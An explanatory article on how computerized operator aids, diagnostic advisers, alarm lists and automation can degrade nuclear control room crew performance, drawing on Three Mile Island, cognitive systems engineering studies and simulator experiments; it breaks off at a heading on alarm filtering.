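# How operator aids and automation can degrade performance in nuclear power plant control rooms

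## The control room, its crew and the aids they were given

An operator aid is any system that selects, interprets or acts on information about a nuclear power plant for the crew in its control room. Some aids sort alarms or display the state of the plant on a screen, while others open valves and start pumps automatically. Manufacturers and utilities developed many of them after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, and expected every one to make the crew's work easier or safer. Some did, but others left crews slower, less aware of the plant or worse at catching errors, at least under some conditions. Human factors engineering and cognitive systems engineering both study why. The first fits equipment, procedures and training to the people who use them, and the second treats people and machines as one unit, called a joint cognitive system.

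### The crew and its work

A nuclear plant uses the heat of a reactor to make steam, which drives a turbine and an electrical generator. A shift supervisor commands the control room. The reactor operator works the panels for the reactor and the water that cools it, while the turbine operator handles the steam, the turbine, the generator and the feedwater, which returns from the turbine to make more steam. A shift engineer, called the shift technical adviser at American plants, stays back from the panels and gives the supervisor an independent view of what the plant is doing. Job titles and crew sizes vary between plants. On the night of the Three Mile Island accident, the principal staff were a shift supervisor, a shift foreman and two control room operators. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, began requiring an engineering adviser on shift only after the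 accident.

In a conventional control room, meters, switches and chart recorders cover long panels. Above them are rows of annunciator tiles, which are labeled windows in fixed places that each light up for one alarm condition. Most of a shift is quiet. The operators watch the panels, keep logs, test standby equipment, adjust power and look up the occasional alarm. One person can monitor the panels during normal operation. *Human Factors Evaluation of Control Room Design and Operator Performance* (Malone, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 1980) surveyed three American control rooms of the same generation and found that all three designs assumed this.

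In a reactor trip, control rods drop into the core and stop the chain reaction within seconds, but the fuel keeps giving off heat, so the crew must keep water moving past it long afterwards. Alarm tiles light up across the panels. The supervisor takes out the emergency operating procedure, the written steps a crew follows after a trip or accident, and reads the first step aloud. This step might be to check whether the pressure in the cooling system is above a certain figure. The operator at the relevant panel finds the meter, reads out the value and usually adds whether it is rising or falling. The supervisor compares the answer with the procedure, then reads the next step or, if the value is wrong, turns to the alternative given in the procedure. When a step calls for an action, the operator repeats the order, carries it out and reports the result.

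This is slow, but the whole room hears every step. One person holds the page while another looks at the panel, so each has a chance to catch the other's slips.

The faults of paper procedures were part of the case for computerizing them. Malone and colleagues found that the emergency procedures at Three Mile Island seldom stated how the plant should respond to a control action, relied heavily on operators' short-term memory and did not make clear which procedure applied to which situation. Names in the procedures also did not match the labels on the controls. The procedures called one valve MU-V16A, but the label on its control read "Emerg. Inject. Flow A", with nothing to connect the two.

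### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 the feedwater pumps stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The turbine and then the reactor tripped, and a relief valve on the cooling system opened to lower the pressure, then stuck open. The crew thought it was shut, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. The operators also saw a high water level reading in one vessel and concluded that the system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency injection that was replacing the loss. The water fell below the top of the core, and the fuel overheated.

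For an NRC inquiry, Malone and colleagues reconstructed the first 150 minutes of the accident, up to when the core was uncovered. They put together a timeline from interviews and existing chronologies, and built a full-scale mockup of the consoles from 280 photographs mounted on foam board. The crew that had been on duty then walked through its actions in front of the mockup.

The control room had more than 750 annunciator lights, some of them outside the main operating area. The designers had grouped them poorly and had not used color or any other marking to distinguish critical alarms, and the alarm sounds did not separate urgent from trivial conditions. There was no tile for a reactor trip. The President's Commission on the accident cited a shift supervisor's testimony that there had never been fewer than 52 alarms lit. A lit tile was therefore weak evidence of a new problem even on an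 ordinary day, and after the trip scores of new alarms came on among the old ones. A computer also printed the alarms in sequence, which could have shown the crew what had happened first, but the printer fell far behind events.

The relief valve had an indicator lamp that was meant to be dark when the valve was closed. Malone and colleagues objected to any design that uses a dark lamp as positive evidence, because a burnt-out bulb looks the same as one that is switched off, and many such indicators at the plant had a single bulb and no means of testing it. A worse defect was that the lamp showed the electrical signal to the valve rather than the valve's position, so it went dark when the controls signaled the valve to close, whether or not the valve closed.

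A second set of valves, on the emergency feedwater line, was closed when it should have been open, and the crew was slow to notice. Operators testified to the President's Commission that a maintenance tag hanging on the panel covered one of the indicator lights for these valves. Nearby, the lamps for another pair of feedwater valves showed whether they were open, closed or moving, but not how far or how fast they moved, so the operator had to keep walking back to check them. Malone and colleagues thought this distraction may have contributed to the delay.

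Their main conclusion was that the human errors came from inadequate equipment design, information presentation, emergency procedures and training, not from deficiencies in the operators. The evidence is strong for the dark lamp and the missing valve positions, which bear directly on decisions the crew got wrong. Other findings show bad design but not that it mattered that night. For example, a short operator standing at the front panels could not see 503 of the 1,900 displays on the vertical panels, and the operators had made about 800 changes to the labels. A list of such faults compiled after an accident cannot show how a crew in a better room would have done. Two plants of the same age had better control rooms in several respects, yet Three Mile Island met the human engineering standards in force when it was designed, which suggests that those standards were inadequate.

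The comparison with those two plants, Calvert Cliffs in Maryland and Oconee in South Carolina, also yielded an early warning about aids. The designers of Three Mile Island had tried to give the operator as much information as possible, while those of the other plants had moved some of it to computer printouts, video displays and system-wide summary alarms. Malone and colleagues judged, without testing it experimentally, that having fewer annunciators probably made it easier to see a pattern in events and find the root cause.

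### The aids that followed

The NRC turned these lessons into requirements. *Task I.D*, the control room design part of its post-accident program, included a review of every control room for design deficiencies and a safety parameter display, a console that shows the few readings most important to safety in one place. Both were meant to help operators prevent accidents or cope with them by giving them better information. Utilities also bought simulators of their own plants, rewrote procedures and in some cases hired human factors specialists. The Electric Power Research Institute, the American utilities' research body, expanded its work in the field.

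Vendors offered much more than the regulator had asked for. Rouse, Kisner and colleagues (1984), in *A Method for Analytical Evaluation of Computer-Based Decision Aids*, remarked that a first survey of the market might suggest more types of aid than types of human decision in need of one. They blamed loose terminology and some sweeping claims by designers. From the field they picked twelve systems that did more than rearrange existing data. With the automatic controls that plants already had, the aids fall into five kinds:

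- Alarm processing suppresses, groups or ranks alarms so that fewer reach the operator at once. One of the twelve systems had the name Handling Alarms with Logic.
- Screen displays replace or supplement the meters on the panels, from a single safety parameter display to a control room in which the crew does everything at workstations.
- Computer-based procedures put the written steps on a screen, and some also read the plant data, evaluate the step or carry it out. The Procedure Prompting System was an early example.
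- Diagnostic advisers infer the cause of a disturbance from the pattern of readings, and may recommend what to do. West Germany's Disturbance Analysis and Surveillance System belonged to this family.
- Automatic control acts on the plant itself.

The last kind is the oldest and was already causing trouble at Three Mile Island. The plant's integrated control system, which coordinated the reactor, the feedwater and the turbine, could switch automatically to a mode in which the rest of the plant followed the turbine. Malone and colleagues noted that nothing on the panel made this change obvious.

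A single product often combines several kinds. All five count as automation under the definition in *The role of automation and humans in nuclear power plants* (1992), a guide by experts from eight countries for the International Atomic Energy Agency. The definition covers any transfer of a human function to a machine, including the processing of information to support an operator's decision. The experts argued that as machines take over the tasks that follow fixed rules, the operator becomes a "situation manager" who deals with unforeseen events. That leaves operators with the hardest part of the job and less practice at the rest. The experts recognized this difficulty and advised designers to make automatic systems fail gradually, so that operators need not suddenly take over work they have seldom done.

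In the late 1980s the NRC asked a panel of the National Academies to look for gaps in human factors research, and the panel complained that the regulator and the utilities had applied purely technical solutions to human problems. It welcomed new displays and simulators but said they dealt with the interface between operator and machine and neglected management, maintenance, shift work and regulation. The panel imagined a crew facing a sudden burst of alarms. A crew member might know exactly what information is needed, but the aid could keep them from getting it because of how its database is organized or because the screen is slow to redraw. The panel gave no measurements, so the scenario doesn't show how often this happens.

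### How researchers measure performance

Most of the measurements come from full-scope simulators, working copies of a control room in which a model of the whole plant drives the instruments. Researchers give licensed crews a scenario, such as a leak combined with a failed pump, and compare how well they perform with and without the aid.

Response time is the easiest measure to record. Researchers measure it from the start of the fault until the crew detects it, names it or acts on it, and they have to specify which endpoint they used. Speed alone can mislead, because a wrong action can be as quick as a right one. At Three Mile Island, operators wrongly cut back the emergency injection within minutes. Researchers therefore also count errors, both steps left out and wrong steps taken. Trained crews make few serious errors in any one scenario, so a single bad run can change the result.

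Specialists can list in advance what a competent crew should detect and do in the scenario, and an experienced observer then scores each crew against the list. This method credits good work that timing alone misses, but it depends on the experts' idea of good work. The scoring is also not blind if the observer can see which crews have the new aid.

Situation awareness is how well an operator or crew knows the plant's present state, understands it and foresees what comes next. One common way to measure it is to freeze the simulator without warning, blank the displays and ask the operators questions, such as whether the level in a tank is rising or falling and where it will be in a few minutes. Researchers check the answers against the simulator's record. The interruptions disturb the work, and operators may begin to watch whatever they expect to be asked about next. Researchers usually measure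 workload, the mental demand that a task places on an operator, by having operators rate effort, time pressure and similar qualities on scales after the run. These ratings reflect how hard the work felt, so they don't establish whether the crew had attention to spare for a second fault.

Most studies have few crews. Licensed operators are scarce, their employers need them on shift, and the simulators are busy with training. Operators trained on one plant's panels cannot readily work at another's. Because the members of a crew work together and produce one result, forty operators in crews of four count as only ten cases. A crew also cannot respond to the same accident a second time as if it were new, so researchers must either vary the scenario between the two conditions or split the crews into smaller groups. With so few cases, a real harm can easily fail to reach statistical significance,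 so "no significant difference" is weak evidence that an aid is safe.

### Three meanings of reduced performance

The claim that an aid reduced performance can mean three different things, and people who argue about aids often have different ones in mind.

The clearest evidence that an aid degrades performance is that crews did worse on average with it than without it. To show this, a study must run comparable crews through comparable scenarios with and without the aid, while the aid works as its designers intended. This result counts against installing the aid at all, at least in the form tested.

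An aid can also help most of the time and do harm only when it is wrong or stops working. Suppose crews without a diagnostic adviser need ten minutes to identify the fault in each of ten scenarios. With the adviser they need six minutes in nine of them, but in the tenth it gives the wrong diagnosis and they need twenty-five. Their average falls to 7.9 minutes, but in one accident out of ten they are fifteen minutes slower than they would have been without the adviser. Whether the adviser is worth using depends on how often the tenth case occurs and how dangerous it is.

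Crews who lose an aid will nearly always do worse than crews who still have it, which may show only that the aid was useful. The more serious finding is that they do worse than crews who never had it, because then the aid has deprived them of something, such as practice or the habit of checking.

Performance can improve on one measure and decline on another. A crew may act sooner while knowing less about the state of the plant, or make fewer errors but take longer over each step. Whether such a crew is better off overall depends on the accident, so it can't be determined from statistics alone. Spending an extra minute to avoid an error does almost no harm when the crew has half an hour to make a decision, but could determine the outcome when it has only two minutes.

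## Diagnostic advisers and the joint cognitive systems explanation

Early diagnostic advisers inferred the cause of a disturbance mostly from rules written by engineers. For example, one rule might be that if pressure in the reactor's cooling system is falling and radiation in one steam line is rising, a tube has probably broken in the steam generator on that line. (A steam generator is a heat exchanger in which hot water from the reactor boils a separate supply of water.) The program compared current readings with its rules and displayed the fault that fit best. Some newer advisers instead learn from data which readings indicate which faults.

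Erik Hollnagel, David Woods, Emilie Roth and Jens Rasmussen, founders of cognitive systems engineering who all worked on nuclear control rooms, argued that a diagnostic adviser changes the crew's work instead of replacing one part of it, so a more accurate machine need not produce a better team. They were rejecting the argument that if a program is right more often than the crew, the crew should be right more often once it has the program. Supporters of that argument could point out that the crew at Three Mile Island misread the accident for more than two hours, and that a program doesn't get tired or forget a symptom.

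### Dividing the tasks

In the approach they opposed, designers list what people do better, such as making sense of an unfamiliar situation, and what computers do better, such as fast calculation, then assign each task accordingly. The National Academies panel that reviewed nuclear human factors research in the 1980s wrote that progress in computing had made the existing lists obsolete. Its more basic objection was that assigning tasks this way assumes a little more engineering will solve any problem involving people, whereas the panel saw such problems as symptoms of faults in the whole system of people and equipment.

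Tasks in a control room depend on each other in ways that a list can miss. The panel gave the example of a mechanical counter that showed the position of a device usually moved by an automatic system. The counter clicked whenever the position changed, and operators used the clicks and their speed to follow what the automatic system was doing, although the counter wasn't designed for this. A silent electronic display could show the position more clearly but leave operators less informed, because they would have to look at it. The panel also cited industrial plants where productivity fell after a change from manual to supervisory control because nobody had supported the new work of supervising.

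Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of human factors*, argue that their field still widely treats people as components of work systems, an idea they trace to a mechanical analogy that goes back at least to Newton. The analogy is misleading for diagnostic advisers because people, unlike pumps or valves, adapt to the equipment around them. An operator who has an adviser may check fewer instruments, check them in a different order, or stop checking them once the program displays an answer.

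Designers still have to divide the work between operators and computers, and the critics of fixed lists did so too. Goodstein (1985), in *Computer Aided Operation of Complex Systems*, reported on a Nordic project whose participants included Rasmussen and Hollnagel. The project broke plant control into a sequence of decisions: detecting a disturbance, identifying and evaluating the plant's state, choosing a goal, planning, acting and monitoring the result. It then divided these between the operators and the computer. Unlike the older approach, the project aimed to make the computer a supportive partner rather than a competitor, which meant designing the exchange between operators and computer as carefully as the division of decisions.

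### The operator as the machine's assistant

Woods's 1985 article *Cognitive Technologies* applied this reasoning to expert systems, programs that use an expert's rules to solve problems. Woods, who then worked for the reactor manufacturer Westinghouse, built the article around a hypothetical computer consultant. The user starts a session, and the program determines which data it needs. The user collects and enters the data, the program outputs a solution, and the user accepts or rejects it, perhaps after asking for an explanation. The designers have concentrated on making the solution usually correct and have left the user whatever they did not automate, which in practice means gathering data and catching wrong answers.

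Catching the adviser's wrong answers is the harder of these jobs. Supervisors who follow a leak from its first symptom learn which readings fit the diagnosis and which don't. If they have only typed in readings, they have to judge the adviser's conclusion without that knowledge. Woods wrote that very little was known about how well people can do this, how much expertise it takes or whether explanations help. Supervisors may also lose the skill they need to check the adviser if it takes over diagnosis.

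Woods quoted an account of a program that lays out integrated circuits but leaves five wires unconnected. An experienced engineer is supposed to finish the job, but doesn't know why the program put anything where it did and so has to rethink the whole layout.

An operator could guard against this by diagnosing the fault independently and then comparing answers, but that saves no effort. It also produces what Woods called a redundant system, in which the person and the machine do the same job, rather than a diverse one, in which they contribute different things. The distinction comes from equipment reliability, where two pumps of different design are less likely than two identical pumps to fail for the same reason.

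An operator who suspects that the adviser is wrong may not feel free to act on that suspicion. The operator is responsible for the plant and in principle has the authority to overrule the adviser, but doing so is hard to defend if the program is usually right and the operator turns out to be wrong. Woods called this a responsibility-authority double bind and predicted that people would respond by always rejecting the machine's output or always accepting it. In either case, the operator no longer exercises the judgment that was the reason for keeping a person in charge.

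Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994), in *Behind Human Error*, called the evidence on such double binds limited but consistent. They asked how much evidence a person needs before disregarding a machine's conclusion, and gave the example of a pulse oximeter, which measures the oxygen in a patient's blood. A reading of 80 percent may mean the patient is in danger or that poor circulation has distorted the measurement. An anesthetist has to act before knowing which, and either choice can look like a blunder after a bad outcome. Woods and colleagues also suggested that teams and organizations often develop a threshold for overruling a machine without any individual deciding on it.

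The way an adviser presents its output can make checking harder still. Many expert systems attach a likelihood to each possible diagnosis. Woods pointed out that the methods used to calculate these figures often justify only a ranking, although the display makes them look like measurements. An operator who sees 0.8 beside a broken tube and 0.4 beside a broken steam pipe may conclude that the first is twice as likely, when the figures justify only ranking it higher. The ranking also doesn't determine what the operator should do, because a less likely fault may be more dangerous.

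Woods based his account of better advice on studies by James Alty and Mike Coombs of people seeking help with a university's computers. In the unsatisfactory sessions, the adviser controlled the conversation, asked for particular facts and gave a solution with little explanation. This often solved a problem similar to the user's but not the actual one. In the successful sessions, the adviser and user shared control and worked out together what the problem was. Woods concluded that a machine adviser should help its user formulate the problem and test a plan, for instance by warning of side effects. These findings may not fully apply to control rooms, because a computer user at a help desk has time to talk the problem through and a crew after a reactor trip may not.

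### Technicians and an expert system

*Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine* (Roth, Bennett and Woods, 1987) is the study most closely associated with this argument. The participants were technicians using an expert system to find faults in electromechanical equipment, not operators in a control room. The system worked like the hypothetical consultant, with the technician as its data gatherer. The system displayed a request for an observation or a test, the technician carried it out and entered the result, and the system used that to choose the next step until it reached a diagnosis.

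The work often departed from the path the designers had planned from symptom to fault. Some instructions did not fully specify the test, so the technician had to guess what the designers had meant. Technicians sometimes misinterpreted a request or entered a wrong result. The rules also did not cover some faults and equipment conditions. After any of these problems, the program could continue as before, basing its later questions on a false premise.

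Roth and colleagues found that the outcome then depended on how the technician had been working. Passive users, who carried out each instruction and waited for the next, tended to follow the program further down the wrong path. Active users, who formed their own idea of the fault and considered why the program was requesting a particular test, did better, although the program's design did not support this way of working. They were better able to notice that a request made no sense, and to correct the entry that had caused it or work around the program.

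This result undermines the idea that an expert system lets a less skilled person perform like an expert, because the technicians needed a good deal of knowledge just to keep the machine on track. The result is weaker evidence that the machine reduced performance, because comparing passive and active users does not show how either group would have done without it. The active technicians may also have been more skilled to begin with, which would explain some of their advantage.

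Applying the finding to a nuclear plant takes some care. A technician at a workbench can stop, repeat a test and start the session again, while a reactor accident continues during the diagnosis. Following a wrong diagnosis would therefore be more dangerous in a control room. But a control room adviser takes most of its readings directly from the plant, which removes the typing errors and many of the vague instructions. A crew also has several people who might object to a wrong diagnosis. The risk of a plant condition that the rules do not cover carries over most directly, because no crew can prevent it by entering data more carefully.

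The National Academies panel cited the study when it asked how designers could avoid "brittle" problem solvers, programs that work well on the problems their designers expected but fail abruptly on others. The panel also objected to the common practice of validating expert systems by checking whether they can reproduce human performance. A program can match an expert's answers on test cases and still be a poor aid to a person who has to decide whether to believe it.

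### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an aid's output without enough checking, or to miss what the aid does not report. Suppose an adviser diagnoses a broken steam pipe when a steam generator tube has broken. A crew that acts on the diagnosis without checking radiation in the steam lines makes the first kind of error. Now suppose the adviser correctly identifies the broken tube, but a pump fails at the same time and the program has no rule for that failure. A crew that overlooks the pump because no message appeared makes the second kind of error.

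A crew that follows an aid's wrong diagnosis is not necessarily biased, because operators can't verify every reading and can sensibly rely more on a source that has usually been right. To establish bias, a researcher has to show that the crew neglected available evidence it would have used without the aid.

The term also implies that the weakness lies in the person, whereas cognitive systems engineers would look first at the job. The passive technicians were doing the job that the expert system's designers had given them. People who are given only data entry and approval to do will check little, even if they have no particular faith in computers.

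The National Research Council's *Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (1997) reported widespread concern in aviation about complacency, the failure to keep watching automation that usually works. It found general agreement that operators should stay alert to what the computer was doing, but not on how to ensure this. The usual approach was to make the operator periodically confirm the computer's proposed solution. The council cited research, including the study by Roth and colleagues, as evidence against this approach. It compared the confirmation to the dead-man's switch on a train, which shows that the driver is alive but not whether he is thinking. Such designs were also meant to counter the out-of-the-loop problem, the difficulty of taking over a process one has been watching rather than controlling.

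### An illustrative calculation

A simple formula shows how an accurate adviser can produce a less accurate team. Let *a* be the proportion of cases in which the aid is right. Let *r* be the team's accuracy when the aid is right, and *w* its accuracy when the aid is wrong. Then

Team accuracy = *a* · *r* + (1 − *a*) · *w*

The following numbers are invented for illustration. A crew without an adviser diagnoses 90 percent of faults correctly. With the adviser, it diagnoses 97 percent correctly when the adviser is right (*r* = 0.97) but only 40 percent when the adviser is wrong (*w* = 0.40). If the adviser is right 95 percent of the time, team accuracy is 0.95 × 0.97 + 0.05 × 0.40, or about 0.94, a gain of four percentage points. If the adviser is right 80 percent of the time, team accuracy is 0.80 × 0.97 + 0.20 × 0.40, or about 0.86, which is lower than the crew's accuracy without the adviser.

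| Accuracy of the aid | Aid alone | Crew alone | Crew with the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.94 |

The adviser neither helps nor hurts the crew when its accuracy is about 0.88. In the bottom row, the team does better than the unaided crew but slightly worse than the machine alone, because the correct diagnoses the crew rejects or mishandles outnumber the errors it catches. Woods had warned that a badly coupled team might do no better than the machine alone, or worse. With these figures, the team does better than both the unaided crew and the machine only when the adviser's accuracy is between about 0.88 and 0.93.

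The calculation so far keeps *r* and *w* fixed as the adviser improves, but both are likely to change. A crew that rarely sees an error has less reason to check. Suppose an upgrade raises the adviser's accuracy from 0.90 to 0.92, and the crew, now more trusting, catches only 10 percent of the adviser's errors instead of 40 percent. Team accuracy falls from 0.91 to 0.90, which is no better than having no adviser.

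Telling the crew to be more skeptical would raise *w*, but the crew would also reject more correct diagnoses, which would lower *r*. Suppose that *w* rises to 0.60 and *r* falls to 0.93. The team's accuracy then rises slightly, from 0.856 to 0.864, if the adviser's accuracy is 0.80, but falls from 0.94 to 0.91 if the adviser's accuracy is 0.95. The right amount of doubt depends on how good the adviser is, which operators may not know for the rare accidents where they would need it most. Better information for telling right output from wrong helps in every case, since it can raise *w* without lowering *r*.

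The formula also does not account for differences in difficulty between cases. The harm from the adviser's errors is the difference between *w* = 0.40 and the unaided crew's accuracy on the same cases, which may not equal its average of 0.90 over all cases. An adviser is likely to fail on confusing faults, which would trouble the crew anyway. Suppose the unaided crew would correctly diagnose 92 percent of the cases that the adviser gets right, but only 52 percent of those that it gets wrong. With an adviser of accuracy 0.95, these figures still average 0.90, but the adviser's errors reduce the crew's accuracy on the difficult cases from 0.52 to 0.40, not from 0.90 to 0.40. The harm is greater if a failed sensor causes the program to err in a way that an operator would easily recognize. The unaided crew might then have been right nearly every time, and the adviser would have caused nearly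 all of the aided crew's errors on those cases.

The formula also counts every wrong diagnosis equally, although some lead to harmless delay and others to core damage. It leaves out time, so it does not measure the benefit of an adviser that helps the crew reach the same answer sooner. It treats a diagnosis as final, while crews revise theirs as new readings come in. It allows only for right or wrong advice, but an adviser may offer two candidate diagnoses or display nothing.

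Robert Sorkin and Woods, and separately D. E. Robinson with Sorkin, analyzed a more detailed model in which an automatic monitor makes a first decision and a person then confirms or rejects it. According to Woods's summary, the pair could do much better or much worse than the monitor alone, depending mainly on how readily the monitor signaled a problem and on the person's workload and way of monitoring. A monitor biased toward or against reporting an event quickly lost its value as evidence, even if it was a sensitive detector by itself. These results are mathematical, so researchers still have to study crews working with advisers to learn which of these effects occur in a control room.

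### Advisers in nuclear plants

Disturbance analysis was the nuclear industry's first large attempt at automatic diagnosis. Engineers worked out in advance how particular failures would spread through the plant and stored this as diagrams linking causes to consequences. During a disturbance, the computer matched incoming signals against the diagrams to find the original failure and predict what would happen next. This was meant to show an operator facing a hundred alarms the one event that had caused them.

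The industry's interest in disturbance analysis declined as it realized how difficult the problem was, according to the National Academies panel. A list of 100 single failures contains 4,950 possible pairs, before allowing for their order, their timing or the state of the plant when they occur. A failed sensor can also make a healthy plant match a diagram for a damaged one. The panel observed that disturbance analysis was returning under the name of artificial intelligence, although the problem of how to give people useful diagnostic information in an emergency was still unsolved. This is evidence that the systems were hard to build, but not that they made crews perform worse.

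The Nordic project tried to support diagnosis without supplying the answer. Its researchers built a small simulator of a plant resembling a pressurized water reactor, introduced faults and asked people to identify the plant's state. The displays showed flows of mass and energy through the plant instead of the pumps, valves and pipes on an ordinary control room display. Goodstein reported that with suitable training and practice people could learn to find and use this unfamiliar information. The result is encouraging for aids that leave the reasoning to the operator. But the report cautioned against comparing the small simulator with a full-scope one, and people can learn to use a display without diagnosing faults faster or more accurately with it.

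Goodstein also acknowledged that less direct involvement in control could weaken operators' feel for the plant and their response to unfamiliar situations, but argued that poor processing and display of information handicapped the operators of the time more often. Refusing new aids to avoid a possible loss of skill would have left that existing problem in place.

Whether an adviser helps may depend on how the operator is trying to diagnose the fault. An operator may recognize a familiar pattern of symptoms, guess at a cause and test the guess, or follow the flow through the plant to find where it departs from normal. The Korean nuclear engineers Kim and Seong argued that an aid can hinder operators when its information does not match the strategy they are using. For example, a ranked list of faults helps an operator who is looking for a guess to test, but an operator who is tracing the flow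 of water between components has to abandon that reasoning halfway to consider the list. This argument is a more specific version of the general claim of cognitive systems engineering, and experiments can test it because it predicts that the same aid will help some operators and hinder others facing the same fault.

The evidence on operator aids in general was mixed when the National Research Council reviewed it in 1997. The council drew on research into supervisory control, in which people oversee computers that control a process, and not all of that research concerned nuclear plants. Some aids meant to compensate for human error had no positive effect in experiments. Several displays helped people during training but did not improve the performance of trained operators, which matters for nuclear plants because their operators are highly trained. But with some designs for a computer assistant,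 one person working with the computer was as effective as two people. The council concluded that research had not yet produced methods that consistently delivered the promised benefits.

These results rule out the strongest version of the pessimistic argument, that a computer adviser is bound to make people perform worse. They fit the joint cognitive systems account, which predicts that results will depend on how person and machine work together. But an account compatible with both success and failure is hard to refute unless it specifies beforehand which designs will fail. The most useful part of the theory is therefore its prediction that data gatherers will do worse than active participants when the program goes wrong. The null results test this prediction only if the experiments included cases in which the aid was wrong.

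A more recent nuclear example is the Computerized Operator Support System, a prototype that Idaho National Laboratory developed with Argonne National Laboratory. It is designed to detect faults early, diagnose them, predict how the plant will behave and recommend actions. *Operator-in-the-Loop Study for a Computerized Operator Support System (COSS)* (Ulrich, Lew and colleagues, 2017) describes versions for the turbine controls and for the system that controls the volume and chemistry of the reactor's cooling water. In the turbine version, part of the screen stays inactive until the software finds a fault. In one example, it warned of a problem with a control valve because the turbine pressure did not match the valve's position and the flow of steam. One version of the warning added a graph of the trend so that operators could see the evidence for the diagnosis.

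The researchers installed the displays among the existing panels of a full-scale simulator and tested them in two studies with a total of three licensed crews. *Computerized operator support system and human performance in the control room* (Vilim, Grelle and colleagues, 2017), published before the last simulator runs, describes an assessment with two crews. Both publications present the system as a way to detect faults earlier than conventional control rooms allow. Earlier detection was the aim of the design, but the studies mainly produced guidance for further development and operators' feedback on the layout, the controls, the trend graphs and the features they wanted. Ulrich and colleagues also identified a problem with cognitive tunneling, in which operators focus on one source of information at the expense of the rest.

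Such feedback is useful while designers can still change a prototype, but it cannot show whether the adviser improves diagnosis. With only three crews, the studies were also unlikely to reveal rare failures. For example, if an adviser gave a wrong diagnosis in 5 percent of scenarios and each of three crews completed four different ones, there would be about a 54 percent chance (0.95¹²) that none of the twelve runs included a wrong diagnosis. Researchers who want to study how crews respond to wrong diagnoses therefore have to make the adviser give them deliberately.

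## Alarm lists and alarm filtering

An alarm system does a simpler job than a diagnostic adviser. It compares each reading with a fixed limit, called a setpoint, and alerts the crew when the reading passes it. Computers allowed designers to replace wall-mounted alarm tiles with lines of text on a screen, and to filter alarms by writing rules for which ones the crew would see. Operators have struggled with long alarm lists during major disturbances, both in experiments and in plants. The evidence on filtering is more favorable, but it shows more clearly that operators like filtering than that it improves their work.

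### What a wall of tiles conveys

Experienced operators rarely have to read an alarm tile, because they know from its position on the wall which system is in trouble. When several tiles light up above the feedwater panel, an operator across the room can see that something is wrong with the feedwater while talking to a colleague. Operators also learn which tiles light up after a common event, such as a turbine trip, and can notice one that does not belong.

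Dark tiles are informative too. If a tile that normally lights after a trip stays dark, some equipment may not have worked as it should. If every tile in a group is dark, the plant system that group covers has no active alarms, provided the alarm system is working.

A chronological list gives each alarm a line of text, usually with the time, the name of the equipment and the reading that passed its limit. The line's position depends only on when the alarm came in, so operators have to read it to learn which part of the plant it concerns. The list also doesn't show when an expected alarm has failed to occur. However, it records the order of events and can include setpoints and current values, which tiles usually leave out.

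In *The Alarm Problem and Directed Attention in Dynamic Fault Management* (1995), Woods explained why it matters that operators have to read an alarm list. An alarm is a signal to shift attention, and it often arrives when the operator is busy with something else. Investigating every alarm would disrupt that work, so the operator has to judge whether an interruption is worthwhile before knowing what it is about. Woods argued that a good signal gives partial information about its subject in a form that people can pick up without stopping what they are doing. A tile's position does this, but operators must stop and read a line of text before they can tell whether it was worth reading.

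### A reactor trip under each design

*Alarm Processing Methods* (Electric Power Research Institute [EPRI], 2003) reported that a trip often sets off hundreds of alarms in the first several minutes, and that operators typically have to ignore them at first. For a mild example, suppose a reactor trips and 150 alarms come in at a steady rate over two minutes. The seventieth indicates that one of two emergency feedwater pumps has started and then failed.

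In a control room with alarm tiles, a horn sounds and tiles start flashing above the reactor and turbine panels. The reactor operator recognizes the pattern of a trip, silences the horn and starts on the emergency operating procedure with the supervisor. The turbine operator looks at the feedwater tiles. The steam generators' low-level tiles are lit, as they often are after a trip, but so is the tile for the failed pump, which is normally dark. Once the operator acknowledges the alarm, the tile stops flashing but stays lit, so if both operators miss it in the first minute, they can still find it in the same place ten minutes later.

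Now suppose the control room has only a list, with the newest alarm at the top and room for 40 lines on the screen. The pump alarm appears after 56 seconds, and newer alarms push it off the screen 32 seconds later. By the end of the two minutes there are 80 newer alarms, so it is at the top of the third page. An operator who reads one line every two seconds would need five minutes to read all 150. Someone has to stop following the procedure to do this, and has to know which alarms are normal after a trip to spot the abnormal one.

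Half an hour later, the list may be more useful than the tiles. The crew wants to know what caused the trip, but 150 lit tiles do not show which came on first. The earliest lines of the list might show that a main feedwater pump failed a few seconds before the turbine tripped.

Tiles also become less useful as more of them light up, as the crew at Three Mile Island found. A modern plant may have several thousand possible alarms, too many to give each its own tile, so designers have to choose which ones to put in a fixed place.

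### Comparisons of tiles and lists

Kragt's *Comparative Simulation Study of Annunciator Systems* (1984) compared three alarm displays using 24 chemical plant trainees who controlled a simulated process: conventional lit windows, a screen that imitated the windows, and a screen that listed alarms as text in the order they occurred. Trainees performed worse with the list and rated the task as harder, and the gap widened when there were many alarms. Because they did better with the imitation windows, which were also on a screen, the result suggests that the trouble lay in presenting alarms one after another and not simply in using a screen. Kragt attributed it to trainees' difficulty recognizing patterns in a list.

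A study of trainees in another industry can't show how large the effect would be for a nuclear crew. Licensed operators know the patterns on their own alarm wall far better than the trainees did, so they might lose more if a list replaced it. But they also have other instruments to use if the list becomes unreadable.

*The Effects of Alarm Display, Processing, and Availability on Crew Performance* (O'Hara, Brown and colleagues, 2000) reports a large experiment for the NRC and reviews earlier studies, including Kragt's. The other studies mostly agreed with Kragt. In an EPRI study, fifteen licensed operators extracted information from an alarm simulator faster and more easily with tiles than with a screen. The screen worked best as a supplement to the tiles, highlighting alarms that were unusual for the event in progress.

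Experience with complete control rooms was similar. In 1988 Matsushita and colleagues described a Japanese design for an advanced control room that showed alarms only on screens. Operators who tried it in simulated scenarios said the screens were adequate for a few alarms but made problems harder to identify during accidents. The designers then added a conventional alarm system. Canadian plants had used screens as a primary alarm display, but a 1985 survey found that they were increasingly turning to conventional annunciators, largely because the alarm lists became unmanageable when something went wrong.

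Reiersen and colleagues (1987) reached the opposite conclusion in an experiment at the Halden Reactor Project, an international research program in Norway. They found no clear advantage for either tiles or a computerized alarm system in detecting abnormal events or locating the deviant reading, and saw no evidence to support building separate tile panels. But only four of their ten participants were operators. The computerized system also had an overview display that combined alarms with plant data, so the result is weak evidence that a plain alarm list works as well as tiles.

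### How filtering works

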